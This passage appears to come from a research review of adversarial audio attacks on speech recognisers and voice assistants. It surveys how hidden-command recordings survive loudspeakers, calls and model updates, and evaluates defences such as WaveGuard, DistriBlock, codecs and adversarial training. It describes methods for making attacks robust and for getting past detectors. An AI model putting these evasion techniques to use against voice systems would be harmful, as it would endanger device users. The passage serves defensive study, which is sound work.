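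Such a test would miss the arrangement that Guo and colleagues propose for speech, in which rejected audio encloses every command, because a gap could surround a command on every side and still be simply connected. In two dimensions, the gap around "stop" is a ring, and a loop running around it can't shrink to a point. In three dimensions, the gap is more like the rubber of a hollow ball. The rubber completely encloses the air, but a loop in it can slide to one side and shrink to a point. With 100,000 dimensions, the loop has even more room to slide.

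Two-dimensional maps have the same problem. A cut across both arms of a horseshoe shows two separate pieces of metal, even though the arms are joined. A plane through the space of recordings can likewise show two separate regions of "stop" that join somewhere outside it. A map like those of Zong and colleagues covers only two of 100,000 directions. Trying more planes doesn't help much, since there are about five billion even counting only those that vary just two samples of the recording.

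The maps are more useful for showing connections than for ruling them out. If a path within a plane stays in the region of "stop", its two ends are also connected in the full space. Likewise, if "stop" and "backward" share a direct border in one plane, they share it in the full space. But they could still share a border somewhere even if every plane examined showed a gap between them.

Fawzi and colleagues' method would be a better way to look for such a contact than a straight mixture of the two words. On an open recogniser, an experimenter could start from recordings of "stop" and "backward" and bend the path between them wherever the system returns nothing or other words, using the CTC loss to pull each midpoint back into one of the two regions. Success would refute the strong claim for that recogniser. With Google's service, the experimenter would have only transcripts to guide the path,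 and the service returns none in the gap.

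## Do adversarial recordings survive loudspeakers, phone calls and model updates?

To reach a voice assistant in someone's room, an attacker has to play the recording aloud, and the microphone captures something different from what the attacker made. The loudspeaker weakens some frequencies, the walls add echoes and the microphone adds noise. If T stands for all these changes together, the attack succeeds only if

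C(T(x + δ)) = t.

A conference call distorts the recording in other ways. An update to the recogniser does not change the recording but replaces C with a new function C′, whose borders lie elsewhere. For the attack to work, the recording must be inside the target's region after either change.

Echoes can change a recording much more than the attacker's perturbation did. An echo half as loud as the direct sound changes a recording by half its amplitude, whereas the average perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's first attack peaked at 1/35 of the speech's amplitude. Voice assistants still work in echoing rooms, so the regions of ordinary speech must extend far in the directions echoes move a recording. An attacker has to find a recording that stays in the target's region when echoes move it. Carlini and Wagner's examples lacked this property and stopped working when played through a loudspeaker.

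### Rehearsing the distortion

Attackers can search for such a point by distorting the recording while they optimise it. The method, called expectation over transformation, comes from work on images. At every step, the attacker draws random distortions T and tries to minimise

average over T of loss(T(x + δ), t) + c × |δ|².

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a version of its algorithm that makes eight copies of the recording, adds a random delay and a different room's echoes to each, and keeps the result that works in the most rooms.

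Adversarial recordings that must survive more distortions tend to lie farther from the original. Carlini and Wagner needed a perturbation about 10 dB louder to survive faint noise, and about 15 dB louder, or more than five times the amplitude, to survive MP3 compression. Compression has no useful gradient, so they computed each step as if compression left the sound unchanged. The individual steps were probably wrong, but their errors largely averaged out.

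Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, used the method to attack DeepSpeech through the air. They kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, added white noise, and simulated echoes with 615 impulse responses. An impulse response records how a single click echoes in a room, and software can use it to make any sound seem to come from that room. They hid each of three phrases in each of two music clips and played the results from half a metre away. For all six combinations, they found a version that worked in ten plays out of ten, and it did so over FM radio as well.

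The perturbations were loud. At a 100% success rate, the signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 13.4 dB to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music. At a 50% success rate, the perturbations were 0.4 to 6.1 dB quieter. Even so, none of the 25 people who listened to each recording heard the hidden phrase, though 32% to 56% noticed something abnormal.

The 100% figure is probably a little too high. Yakura and Sakuma played about 500 intermediate versions for each combination and reported the faintest one that never failed. A version whose true success rate is 90% has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so some of the versions they reported may have passed by chance.

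With simulated rooms, the attack needed a much smaller perturbation. Without the impulse responses, "hello world" still worked over the air, but the SNR fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB for one clip and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB for the other, so the perturbation was louder than the music. The attack failed without the frequency limit or the noise. All three phrases needed less perturbation in a pop song with vocals than in a cello suite. This supports Carlini and Wagner's view that existing speech helps the attacker, although the comparison covers only two clips.

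Several teams simulated rooms so that the attacker wouldn't need to know the real room's acoustics. Qin and colleagues computed echoes from a room's dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. *Imperio* (2019) reports recordings that fooled Kaldi in rooms the attack had not been adapted to.

### Across a room

These are the main physical results for targeted attacks that played a complete recording:

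| Attack | Target | Distance | Recordings and plays | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma, 2018 | DeepSpeech | 50 cm | 6 recordings, 10 plays each | 100% |
| NI-Occam, 2021 | five assistants | 15 cm | 10 recordings per assistant, up to 3 plays | 52% |
| PhantomSound, 2023 | four speech services | 50 cm | 5 recordings per service, 5 plays each | 76–84% |
| PhantomSound, 2023 | four assistants | 50 cm | 5 recordings per assistant, 5 plays each | 44–64% |
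| White-box attack, 2026 | wav2vec 2.0 | not stated | 1 recording, 10 plays | 40% |

NI-Occam, the query-free attack by Zheng and colleagues, uses gradients from the attacker's own model to rebuild, inside another recording, the parts of a spoken command that recognition depends on. In a quiet laboratory, six of ten recordings worked on each of Siri, Microsoft's Cortana and iFlytek's assistant, and four of ten on each of Google Assistant and Amazon Echo, for an average of 52%. The average SNR was 9.65 dB. A recording counted as successful if at least one of three plays worked. If every play had the same independent chance of working, a 52% success rate within three plays would mean about 22% per play.

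Zheng and colleagues also tested ten recordings made by mixing a command with another recording at 7 dB, without any optimisation. Siri carried out the command in five of them, almost as many as with NI-Occam, while the other assistants did so in one or two. Most listeners understood the command in these mixtures at first hearing, compared with about 6% for NI-Occam. The optimisation therefore did more to hide the command from people than to make Siri carry it out.

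PhantomSound did better on the speech services than on the assistants, for which it had not been optimised directly. Guo and colleagues made the recordings using the speech services and assumed that each company's assistant works similarly to its service. The target command worked in 11 of 25 plays on Google Home, 12 on Google Assistant, and 16 each on Cortana and Echo. They played only recordings that had already worked as files, so these rates measure how often a successful recording still works when played aloud, not how often the whole attack succeeds.

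PhantomSound can also play the perturbation alone while the victim speaks. To make the attack less sensitive to timing, the search averages its loss over four delays, 100 milliseconds apart, which quadruples the queries needed for each gradient estimate. Success still fell steadily as the delay grew. On the services, this version produced the target in 68% to 76% of plays.

In the newest targeted result, recordings that succeeded in every simulated room often failed in a real one. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes a search through more than 700 simulated rooms, each with a sofa and a curtain, that stopped only when wav2vec 2.0 returned the exact target in all of them. Played from a small loudspeaker to a laptop's microphone, the best recording worked four times out of ten. Most failures were near misses, since the average word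 error rate was 9%. Leaving the simulated rooms out of the search reduced the success rate to zero, and leaving out random shifts in time reduced it to one in ten.

Partly hiding the perturbation under the masking thresholds unexpectedly raised the success rate from 0% to 40%. The masked version took 11.5 hours to compute and the unmasked version took one, so the extra optimisation may explain the improvement. People could still hear the perturbation as noise.

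Distance weakens these attacks, though not evenly. Cheng and colleagues made a playback version of ALIF, which keeps a distorted command only if the service recognises it both with and without added white noise. They tested seven recordings with several loudspeakers in two rooms. These are the numbers that worked with one of the loudspeakers:

| Distance | Echo, bedroom | Cortana, bedroom | Echo, meeting room | Cortana, meeting room |
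|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 50 cm | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 m | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 m | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that stronger echoes in the meeting room caused the failures there, since their search had accounted for noise but not echoes. With another loudspeaker, however, Cortana accepted five of the seven recordings at 15 cm and all seven at a metre, so small differences in the table mean little. White-box attacks may work at longer distances. Zheng and colleagues cite one, Metamorph, that succeeded 90% of the time at up to 6 metres.

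Untargeted attacks have an easier task. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests one by playing 100 utterances from three people through a loudspeaker and recording them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered speech played the same way. Playback weakened the attack little, if at all, perhaps because its changes resemble natural variation in speech, which loudspeakers and microphones are built to preserve. The paper calls this an initial test, with few people and devices and a fixed volume.

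These experiments give only a rough idea of how vulnerable products are in 2026. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The assistants are also old, as Zheng and colleagues used a first-generation Echo and an iPhone 11. The 2026 papers on recognisers don't test a commercial assistant. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) includes physical tests on current AI agents that accept sound, some at 2 to 5 metres, but its attacks play spoken instructions over the user's speech instead of adding a faint perturbation.

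### Through a conference call

In *When Evil Calls* (2022), Liu, Yu and colleagues studied what happens to adversarial recordings in Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet. Calls compress the sound, suppress noise, filter out some frequencies and lose packets of data. Noise suppression is a particular problem for an attacker because it is designed to remove sounds that don't resemble speech.

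The researchers first repeated eight earlier attacks with Zoom between the attacker and a speech-to-text service. Six failed on all ten recordings, including Yakura and Sakuma's, which was designed to survive playback in a room. A seventh worked on one recording. Several of these attacks were designed for other recognisers, so Zoom may not be the only reason they failed. The eighth, Occam, which keeps the target transcript throughout its search, worked on all ten, but its SNR fell from 15.33 to 9.42 dB, so the perturbation had about four times the power.

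The TAINT attack searches for a working recording by sending each trial version through a real call in the conferencing software before the service transcribes it, so the attacker doesn't need a formula for what the software does to the audio. With up to 1,500 queries per recording, all ten commands worked on all 20 combinations of five conferencing programs and four transcription services. The average SNR was between 9.9 and 18.4 dB.

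In a harder test, the victim's computer played the call aloud near a voice assistant, so the recording had to survive both the call and the room. At half a metre, at least eight of ten recordings worked within three plays for nearly every combination of assistant and calling app. The main exception was Google Assistant over Teams, where five worked. Liu and colleagues suggest that Google Assistant's speech detector may have rejected the aeroplane noise that hid the command. If so, those recordings fell into the gap at the first stage, before the network could transcribe them. At 1.5 metres over Zoom, between three and six of ten worked on the first play, depending on the room and the loudspeaker.

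Only very poor connections made the recordings less effective. All ten still worked against Microsoft's service at 0.8 megabits per second with 2% of packets lost, but only five did at 0.4 megabits per second with 6% lost. Other voices interfered more. When someone else was talking in the meeting, one recording in ten worked on the first play, although all of them worked within ten plays. Speech from a television or a person in the victim's room had the same effect.

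### When the border moves

Companies retrain their recognisers without notice, which can stop old adversarial recordings from working. An update may be why KenKu later failed on Alibaba's service. Zheng and colleagues report that Devil's Whisper failed on updated versions of Siri. An attacker can test a recording against different echoes in advance, but has no comparable way to test it against the next version of a private model.

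Cheng and colleagues ran a direct test of ageing. On 1 October 2022 they had between 50 and 100 working ALIF recordings for each of four services, and they tried them again in January:

| Service | Still working on 1 January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% |
| Tencent | 94.12% |
| Microsoft Azure | 91.53% |
| iFlytek | 74.03% |

The rates were the same in three more tests up to 16 January.

Cheng and colleagues argue that retraining moves the decision boundary, but that ALIF's recordings should keep working because the attack changes the features of speech and can leave the recordings farther from the boundary. The test supports the claim that the recordings last, but not necessarily this explanation. They didn't test conventional adversarial examples over the same three months, and they don't know what the companies changed in that time. Amazon's perfect score might mean only that Amazon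 hadn't changed its model much.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with ALIF's method, which distorts a command as much as the service allows and so should bring the recording closer to the boundary. A simpler reason for the recording's durability is that it is still a distorted version of the spoken command. Companies retrain their models to understand unclear speech better, so an update may keep such a recording in the command's region or even move it deeper inside. A conventional adversarial example sounds like something other than the command, so a better recogniser is less likely to transcribe it as the command.

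### Use outside research

There appears to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial recording against an unwitting victim. The successes described here come from researchers who attacked devices in their own laboratories or commercial services through their own accounts. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a victim who hears a burst of noise and then finds a light switched off would probably assume the assistant had malfunctioned.

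Attackers may also have little need for the technique. Someone who can place a loudspeaker half a metre from a voice assistant can play the plain command when nobody is in the room. Hiding the command is useful mainly when people are present, and if they are talking, the hidden command is much less likely to work on the first attempt.

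## Does refusing unclear audio, or any other defence, protect a system?

Refusing unclear audio gives some protection against attackers who depend on the system's replies, and almost none against anyone else. The PhantomSound attack depends heavily on those replies. In untargeted tests by Guo and colleagues, Google's service, which was the most likely to return no text, took the most queries to fool, and Amazon's, which always returned text, took the fewest. The order was the same for the listed targeted attacks, which took an average of 1,997 queries on Google's service, 1,548 on IBM's, 1,232 on Microsoft's and 1,229 on Amazon's.

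Four services are too few to show that refusal caused the difference. Even if refusal had no effect, there would be a one in twelve chance that Google's service would be the hardest to attack and Amazon's the easiest. The services also differ in other ways, and the averages for targeted attacks leave out those that failed. A better test would be to run the same attack on one open recogniser with and without a confidence threshold.

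Other attackers don't need the replies that refusal withholds. Those with white-box access can compute the CTC loss even when the transcript is empty. ZQ-Attack sends nothing to the target until the recording is finished, and Occam relies only on whether the transcript matches the intended one. Refusal may force these attackers to use a louder perturbation, because their recording must also pass the service's threshold. An attacker who wants the system to return no transcript succeeds whenever it refuses.

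Refusing unclear audio also creates problems for ordinary users. In the comparison of eleven recognisers described earlier, Google's Gemini returned nothing in time for 67 of 100 sentences recorded with other people talking in the background. Speakers whose accents are rare in the training data are probably refused more often too, because recognisers will more often score their words below a confidence threshold. This is only an inference, since the detector studies below compare languages and noise levels rather than accents.

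Even rare false alarms add up, because nearly all speech is harmless. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) argue that a voice interface therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose one recording in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but refuses 1% of harmless recordings. It would refuse about 1,000 harmless recordings for each attack it stopped.

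### Changing the recording slightly

WaveGuard makes use of the fact that a quiet adversarial recording usually lies just inside its region, as does the detector by Zong and colleagues that looks for steep surroundings. It transcribes the recording x and an altered copy g(x), and flags the recording if

character error rate between C(x) and C(g(x)) > t,

where t is a threshold. Ordinary speech is usually far enough from a border for both transcripts to be similar. If a system refuses everything that WaveGuard flags, it creates a gap along the borders between regions, much like the one that Guo and colleagues describe.

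Hussain and colleagues tested five ways of altering audio with DeepSpeech. The three simple ones were lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding the samples, and weakening high and low frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description of speech, either the energy in 80 mel bands or linear predictive coding (LPC), a model of the human vocal tract. In the table, the attacker who knows the defence looks for a recording that is transcribed as the target phrase both before and after the alteration. A detection accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

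| Alteration | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware | Peak of the aware attacker's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | −32.7 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | −36.7 dB |
| Weakened frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | −44.1 dB |
| Mel bands | 100% | 95.5% | −29.4 dB |
| LPC | 100% | 86% | −29.4 dB |

Without any defence, the perturbation peaked at −45.3 dB, so the attacker had to make it only about 1 dB louder to get past the frequency filter. The three simple alterations tended to change the transcripts of the aware attacker's recordings less than those of ordinary speech, which suggests that the recordings lay well inside the target's decision region.

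The mel and LPC versions were harder to defeat because the software discards most of the sound's detail and then rebuilds it, and the perturbation has to survive that process. The attacker could still defeat them, but only with clearly audible perturbations, at −15.1 dB for mel and −16.7 dB for LPC.

Universal perturbations, which aim only to make the transcript wrong, were harder to detect even when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Detection accuracy was between 83% and 92%.

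### PhantomSound's own tests

Guo and colleagues tested three simple defences by altering 1,190 PhantomSound recordings before sending them to the four services. They didn't adapt the attack to the defences, but it often still worked. When they halved the sampling rate from 16 to 8 kHz, the attack succeeded 92.4% of the time on Microsoft's service, 87.5% on Amazon's, 71.4% on IBM's and 63.3% on Google's. At 4 kHz, IBM's and Amazon's services resisted about 60% of the attacks, and Google's didn't accept the recordings.

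A filter that removed frequencies above 4 kHz made hardly any difference. This is odd, because sampling at 8 kHz also removes those frequencies. Perhaps some services process low-rate files differently, for example with a model trained on telephone speech. In that case, the change of model, rather than the loss of high frequencies, may have stopped the attacks.

Rounding affected only IBM's service, where the attack's success rate fell to 73%, 61% and 47% as samples were rounded to multiples of 256, 512 and 1,024. WaveGuard also rounds in steps of about 1,024, but it detected nearly all Carlini–Wagner attacks. The size of the perturbation probably explains the difference. Rounding to multiples of 1,024 changes samples by a root mean square of about 300. In the WaveGuard tests, the undefended attack's perturbation peaked at 81, whereas a PhantomSound perturbation at the level its developers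 call unnoticeable has a typical amplitude of about 820.

These success rates may also overstate how well the attack works. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the recordings were targeted. If any wrong transcript counted as a success for the attacker, then so did errors that arose because an alteration garbled the speech. They also don't report how the alterations affected ordinary speech.

The attacks were more successful against liveness detectors, which are meant to tell a person from a loudspeaker. Three such detectors accepted the combined sound 95% to 100% of the time when the perturbation played while the user was speaking, because it contained a live voice. One of them, Void, accepted fewer than 15% of complete adversarial recordings from two earlier attacks.

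### Sending speech through a codec

A neural audio codec compresses speech by replacing its features with the nearest patterns from a learned list, called a codebook. Each later codebook approximates what the earlier ones left out. A slightly perturbed recording can end up with the same patterns as the original, which removes the perturbation.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural codecs and two conventional ones by running audio through each before passing it to two speech recognisers. The table gives word error rates under an untargeted attack designed without taking the codec into account. The perturbation's peak amplitude was a thousandth of the speech's.

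| Codec | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Without an attack or a codec, the error rates were 5.3% for Whisper and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0. MP3 and Opus degraded wav2vec 2.0's transcripts more than the attack did. Mimi probably degrades transcripts of ordinary speech modestly, since Whisper's error rate with Mimi was only 3.7 points above its baseline even under attack.

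A neural codec's choice of the nearest pattern changes in jumps, so an attacker who knows about the codec often treats it as if it left the sound unchanged, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3. With a perturbation five times as large, this attack gave Whisper behind the neural codecs an error rate of only about 7%, compared with 77% for an attack on Whisper without a codec.

Prescott and colleagues found that this apparent protection came largely from poor gradients. While optimising the perturbation, they replaced the nearest pattern with a weighted average of all the patterns in the codebook. Pattern eⱼ gets a weight proportional to

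exp(−|r − eⱼ|² / τ),

where r is the feature to be replaced. As the attack lowers τ, the average approaches the nearest pattern. They then tested the result on the real codec. Error rates were substantially higher at low and medium numbers of codebooks, and the advantage of medium settings mostly disappeared. They tested only untargeted attacks, so it's unclear how well a codec would stop someone who wants a particular phrase.

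### Changing the recogniser slightly

A defender can slightly shift the boundaries between the recogniser's decision regions instead of altering the recording. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the numerical precision of the network's calculations. It uses a 32-bit number format (FP32) and two 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16), which round differently. The system can pick a format at random for each recording, or run all three and flag the recording if the transcripts differ.

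Varying the number format at random barely affects the transcription of ordinary speech. Whisper's word error rate on clean audiobook recordings stayed at about 2%. The clearest exception was an attention model with recurrent layers, trained in FP16, whose error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

Choosing the number format at random stops only some attacks, partly because one time in three the system picks the format that the attacker used. Targeted recordings made for Whisper in FP32 still produced exactly the target text 56% of the time. Against a transformer recogniser, recordings with changes hidden below the masking thresholds still worked 85% to 88% of the time.

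Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary recording, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Detecting attacks by comparing the three transcripts scored 0.91 to 0.98 for the CTC and recurrent models, but only 0.75 to 0.86 for the transformer and Whisper.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by minimising the average loss over all three formats. Every such attack succeeded, and on German speech the detector's score fell to 0.47 or 0.48. The attacks lowered segmental SNR, which is the SNR averaged over short frames, by only 1 to 2 dB more. The borders for the three formats must therefore be close enough together that a small extra change puts a recording inside the target's region for all of them.

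### Looking for hesitation

An attack that stops as soon as the wanted symbol leads will often leave the network undecided. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, look for signs of this in the probabilities that the network gives to each token. One of their measures is the entropy of a frame,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.69 with natural logarithms, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Their simplest detector averages a measure over the recording and flags values that are unusual for ordinary speech. The measure that worked best overall was the median token probability. The check takes about 20 milliseconds per recording, but it needs access to the network's probabilities.

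Across seven recognisers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin, the detector scored an average of 0.99 at telling targeted attacks from clean speech, and 0.97 with noisy speech. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 1%, it classified 91.6% of recordings correctly.

Untargeted attacks were much harder to detect. On three of them, the same detector was right only 69.5% of the time and flagged 49% of clean recordings. The false-alarm rate was high because the threshold had to catch at least half of the attacks. A system that refused every flagged recording would be useless for everyday dictation.

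When the attacker knew about the detector DistriBlock and added a penalty for unusual scores, nearly all attacks still produced the target text, and the detector's accuracy fell to 45%. But the recordings became much noisier, with segmental SNR on an English recogniser dropping from 14.9 to 0.2 dB. Pizarro and colleagues exploited the added noise by comparing transcripts before and after noise removal, which brought accuracy back up to about 93%.

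However, they added this check after making the attacks, so the attacker could not adapt to it. WaveGuard's frequency filter also worked well until the attacker took it into account. Attackers may be able to get past DistriBlock with less noise than the 2023 attack on a German model, which needed noise far louder than the speech. In the 2026 tests by Pizarro and colleagues, an attack on German CTC models lowered the score of a version of DistriBlock to about 0.7 at roughly 15 dB.

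Combining DistriBlock with PVP forced attackers to add louder noise to evade detection. When the detector measured entropy in all three number formats, the attacks' segmental SNR fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. The detector still did no better than guessing, so any protection came from people being able to hear the noise.

The noise-removal check raises more false alarms for people in noisy places. In its best case, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 95.1% when the ordinary recordings contained background noise. The attacks were the same in both tests, so the drop came entirely from false alarms, about four more per 100 ordinary recordings. For the Italian recogniser, the increase was 13 per 100.

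### Removing what people can't hear

Perturbations hidden by masking work because recognisers respond to sounds that people can't hear. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) removes those sounds and retrains Kaldi on what is left. Its filter deletes every component that doesn't exceed the hearing threshold by a chosen margin, and everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz. Two recordings that are identical after filtering get the same transcript, so the attacker has to change something that the filter keeps.

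The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and tried to alter 50 recordings so that the system would transcribe each as "send secret financial report". In the table, an attack counts as successful if it worked with any of four step sizes.

| Margin above the hearing threshold | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
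| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

Removing only the inaudible parts stopped none of the attacks and made the average perturbation 2.4 dB louder. Most of the protection came from higher margins, where the filter also removes sounds that people can hear. The word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 5.9% without the filter to 6.1% at a margin of 0 dB and to 7.8%, about a third higher than without the filter, at 14 dB. These figures are for newspaper sentences read aloud, so the effect on accuracy could be different in a noisy room.

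Zero successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. But at a margin of 12 dB, the two successful perturbations already had about 36 times the power of the speech by this measure. Eisenhofer and colleagues accept that no filter can stop every attack, because an attacker can always replace the recording with the spoken command. They aimed to make attacks audible, and a listening study with 355 people confirmed that the altered recordings were easy to tell from ordinary ones.

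### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked recordings with their correct transcripts to the training data, which pushes the border away from ordinary speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares it with several other defences on Whisper-small. AudioPure rebuilds the speech with a generative model, and the last column takes a vote between number formats, as in PVP. The figures are word error rates on English audiobooks:

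| Recording | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | Precision vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM, a stronger gradient attack | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Sound that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 6.8% | 79.5% |
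| Attack on speech features | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

The sound that silences Whisper was the most effective attack on the undefended model, but four of the five defences nearly eliminated its effect. Shen (2025) also found in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* that a low-pass filter could defend effectively against attacks that suppress Whisper's output. Altering the audio may therefore work better against these attacks than refusing unclear recordings, since a refusal also produces no transcript, which is what the attacker wants.

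All the attacks in the table were computed on the undefended model, so the low error rates are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts to them. The attack on speech features got past every defence without being adapted to any of them. It probably succeeded because adversarial training protects only a small neighbourhood around each waveform, and the vocoder's output can lie far outside it.

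A company that fine-tunes a public recogniser can direct its training at the likeliest attack. Nafez and colleagues compare two objectives, using a linear approximation. Standard adversarial training minimises roughly

loss + ε × |gradient|,

which makes the model less sensitive in every direction. If the attacker computes perturbations on the public model, the company can instead minimise

loss + ε × (gradient · u),

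where u is the direction that harms the public model most. Their full method, TransferBreaker, reduced the average word error rate under such attacks from 92.6% to 27.8%. Without an attack or the defence, it was 16.4%.

An attacker who knows the method can apply the same training to a copy of the public model and compute perturbations on that copy. Training against the public model alone gave limited protection against this attacker, so Nafez and colleagues added perturbations based on the gradients of both the public and private models. This substantially improved protection against the informed attacker but weakened it against the simpler attack. Another part of their method only partly made up for that loss.

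The choice of recogniser may provide some protection. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's design helps it resist perturbations computed on CTC models, but they leave open whether an attacker could overcome this by computing the perturbations on Whisper as well.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the recording before transcription. In its full form, the system transcribes many noisy copies and combines the results. A quiet adversarial recording near a border is then likely to fail, because most of its noisy copies fall outside the target transcript's region. Żelasko and colleagues note that the amount of noise sets the balance between robustness and accuracy.

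*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adds to randomized smoothing speech enhancement, which cleans up the noisy copies, and a method that combines several transcripts into one. It reports that the defence withstood every attack with inaudible distortion, including those adapted to it, and kept a low error rate on ordinary speech.

Smoothing can also come with a mathematical guarantee. If a classifier gives the same label to a share p of the noisy copies, no perturbation with a total length below

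R = σ × z(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the typical size of the noise in each sample, and z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9, R is about 1.28σ. The noise itself has a total length of about 126σ in a one-second clip with 16,000 samples. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations about 40 dB fainter than the noise that the defender adds. A speech recogniser may not get even that, since its noisy copies can produce many slightly different transcripts, none of them with a majority.
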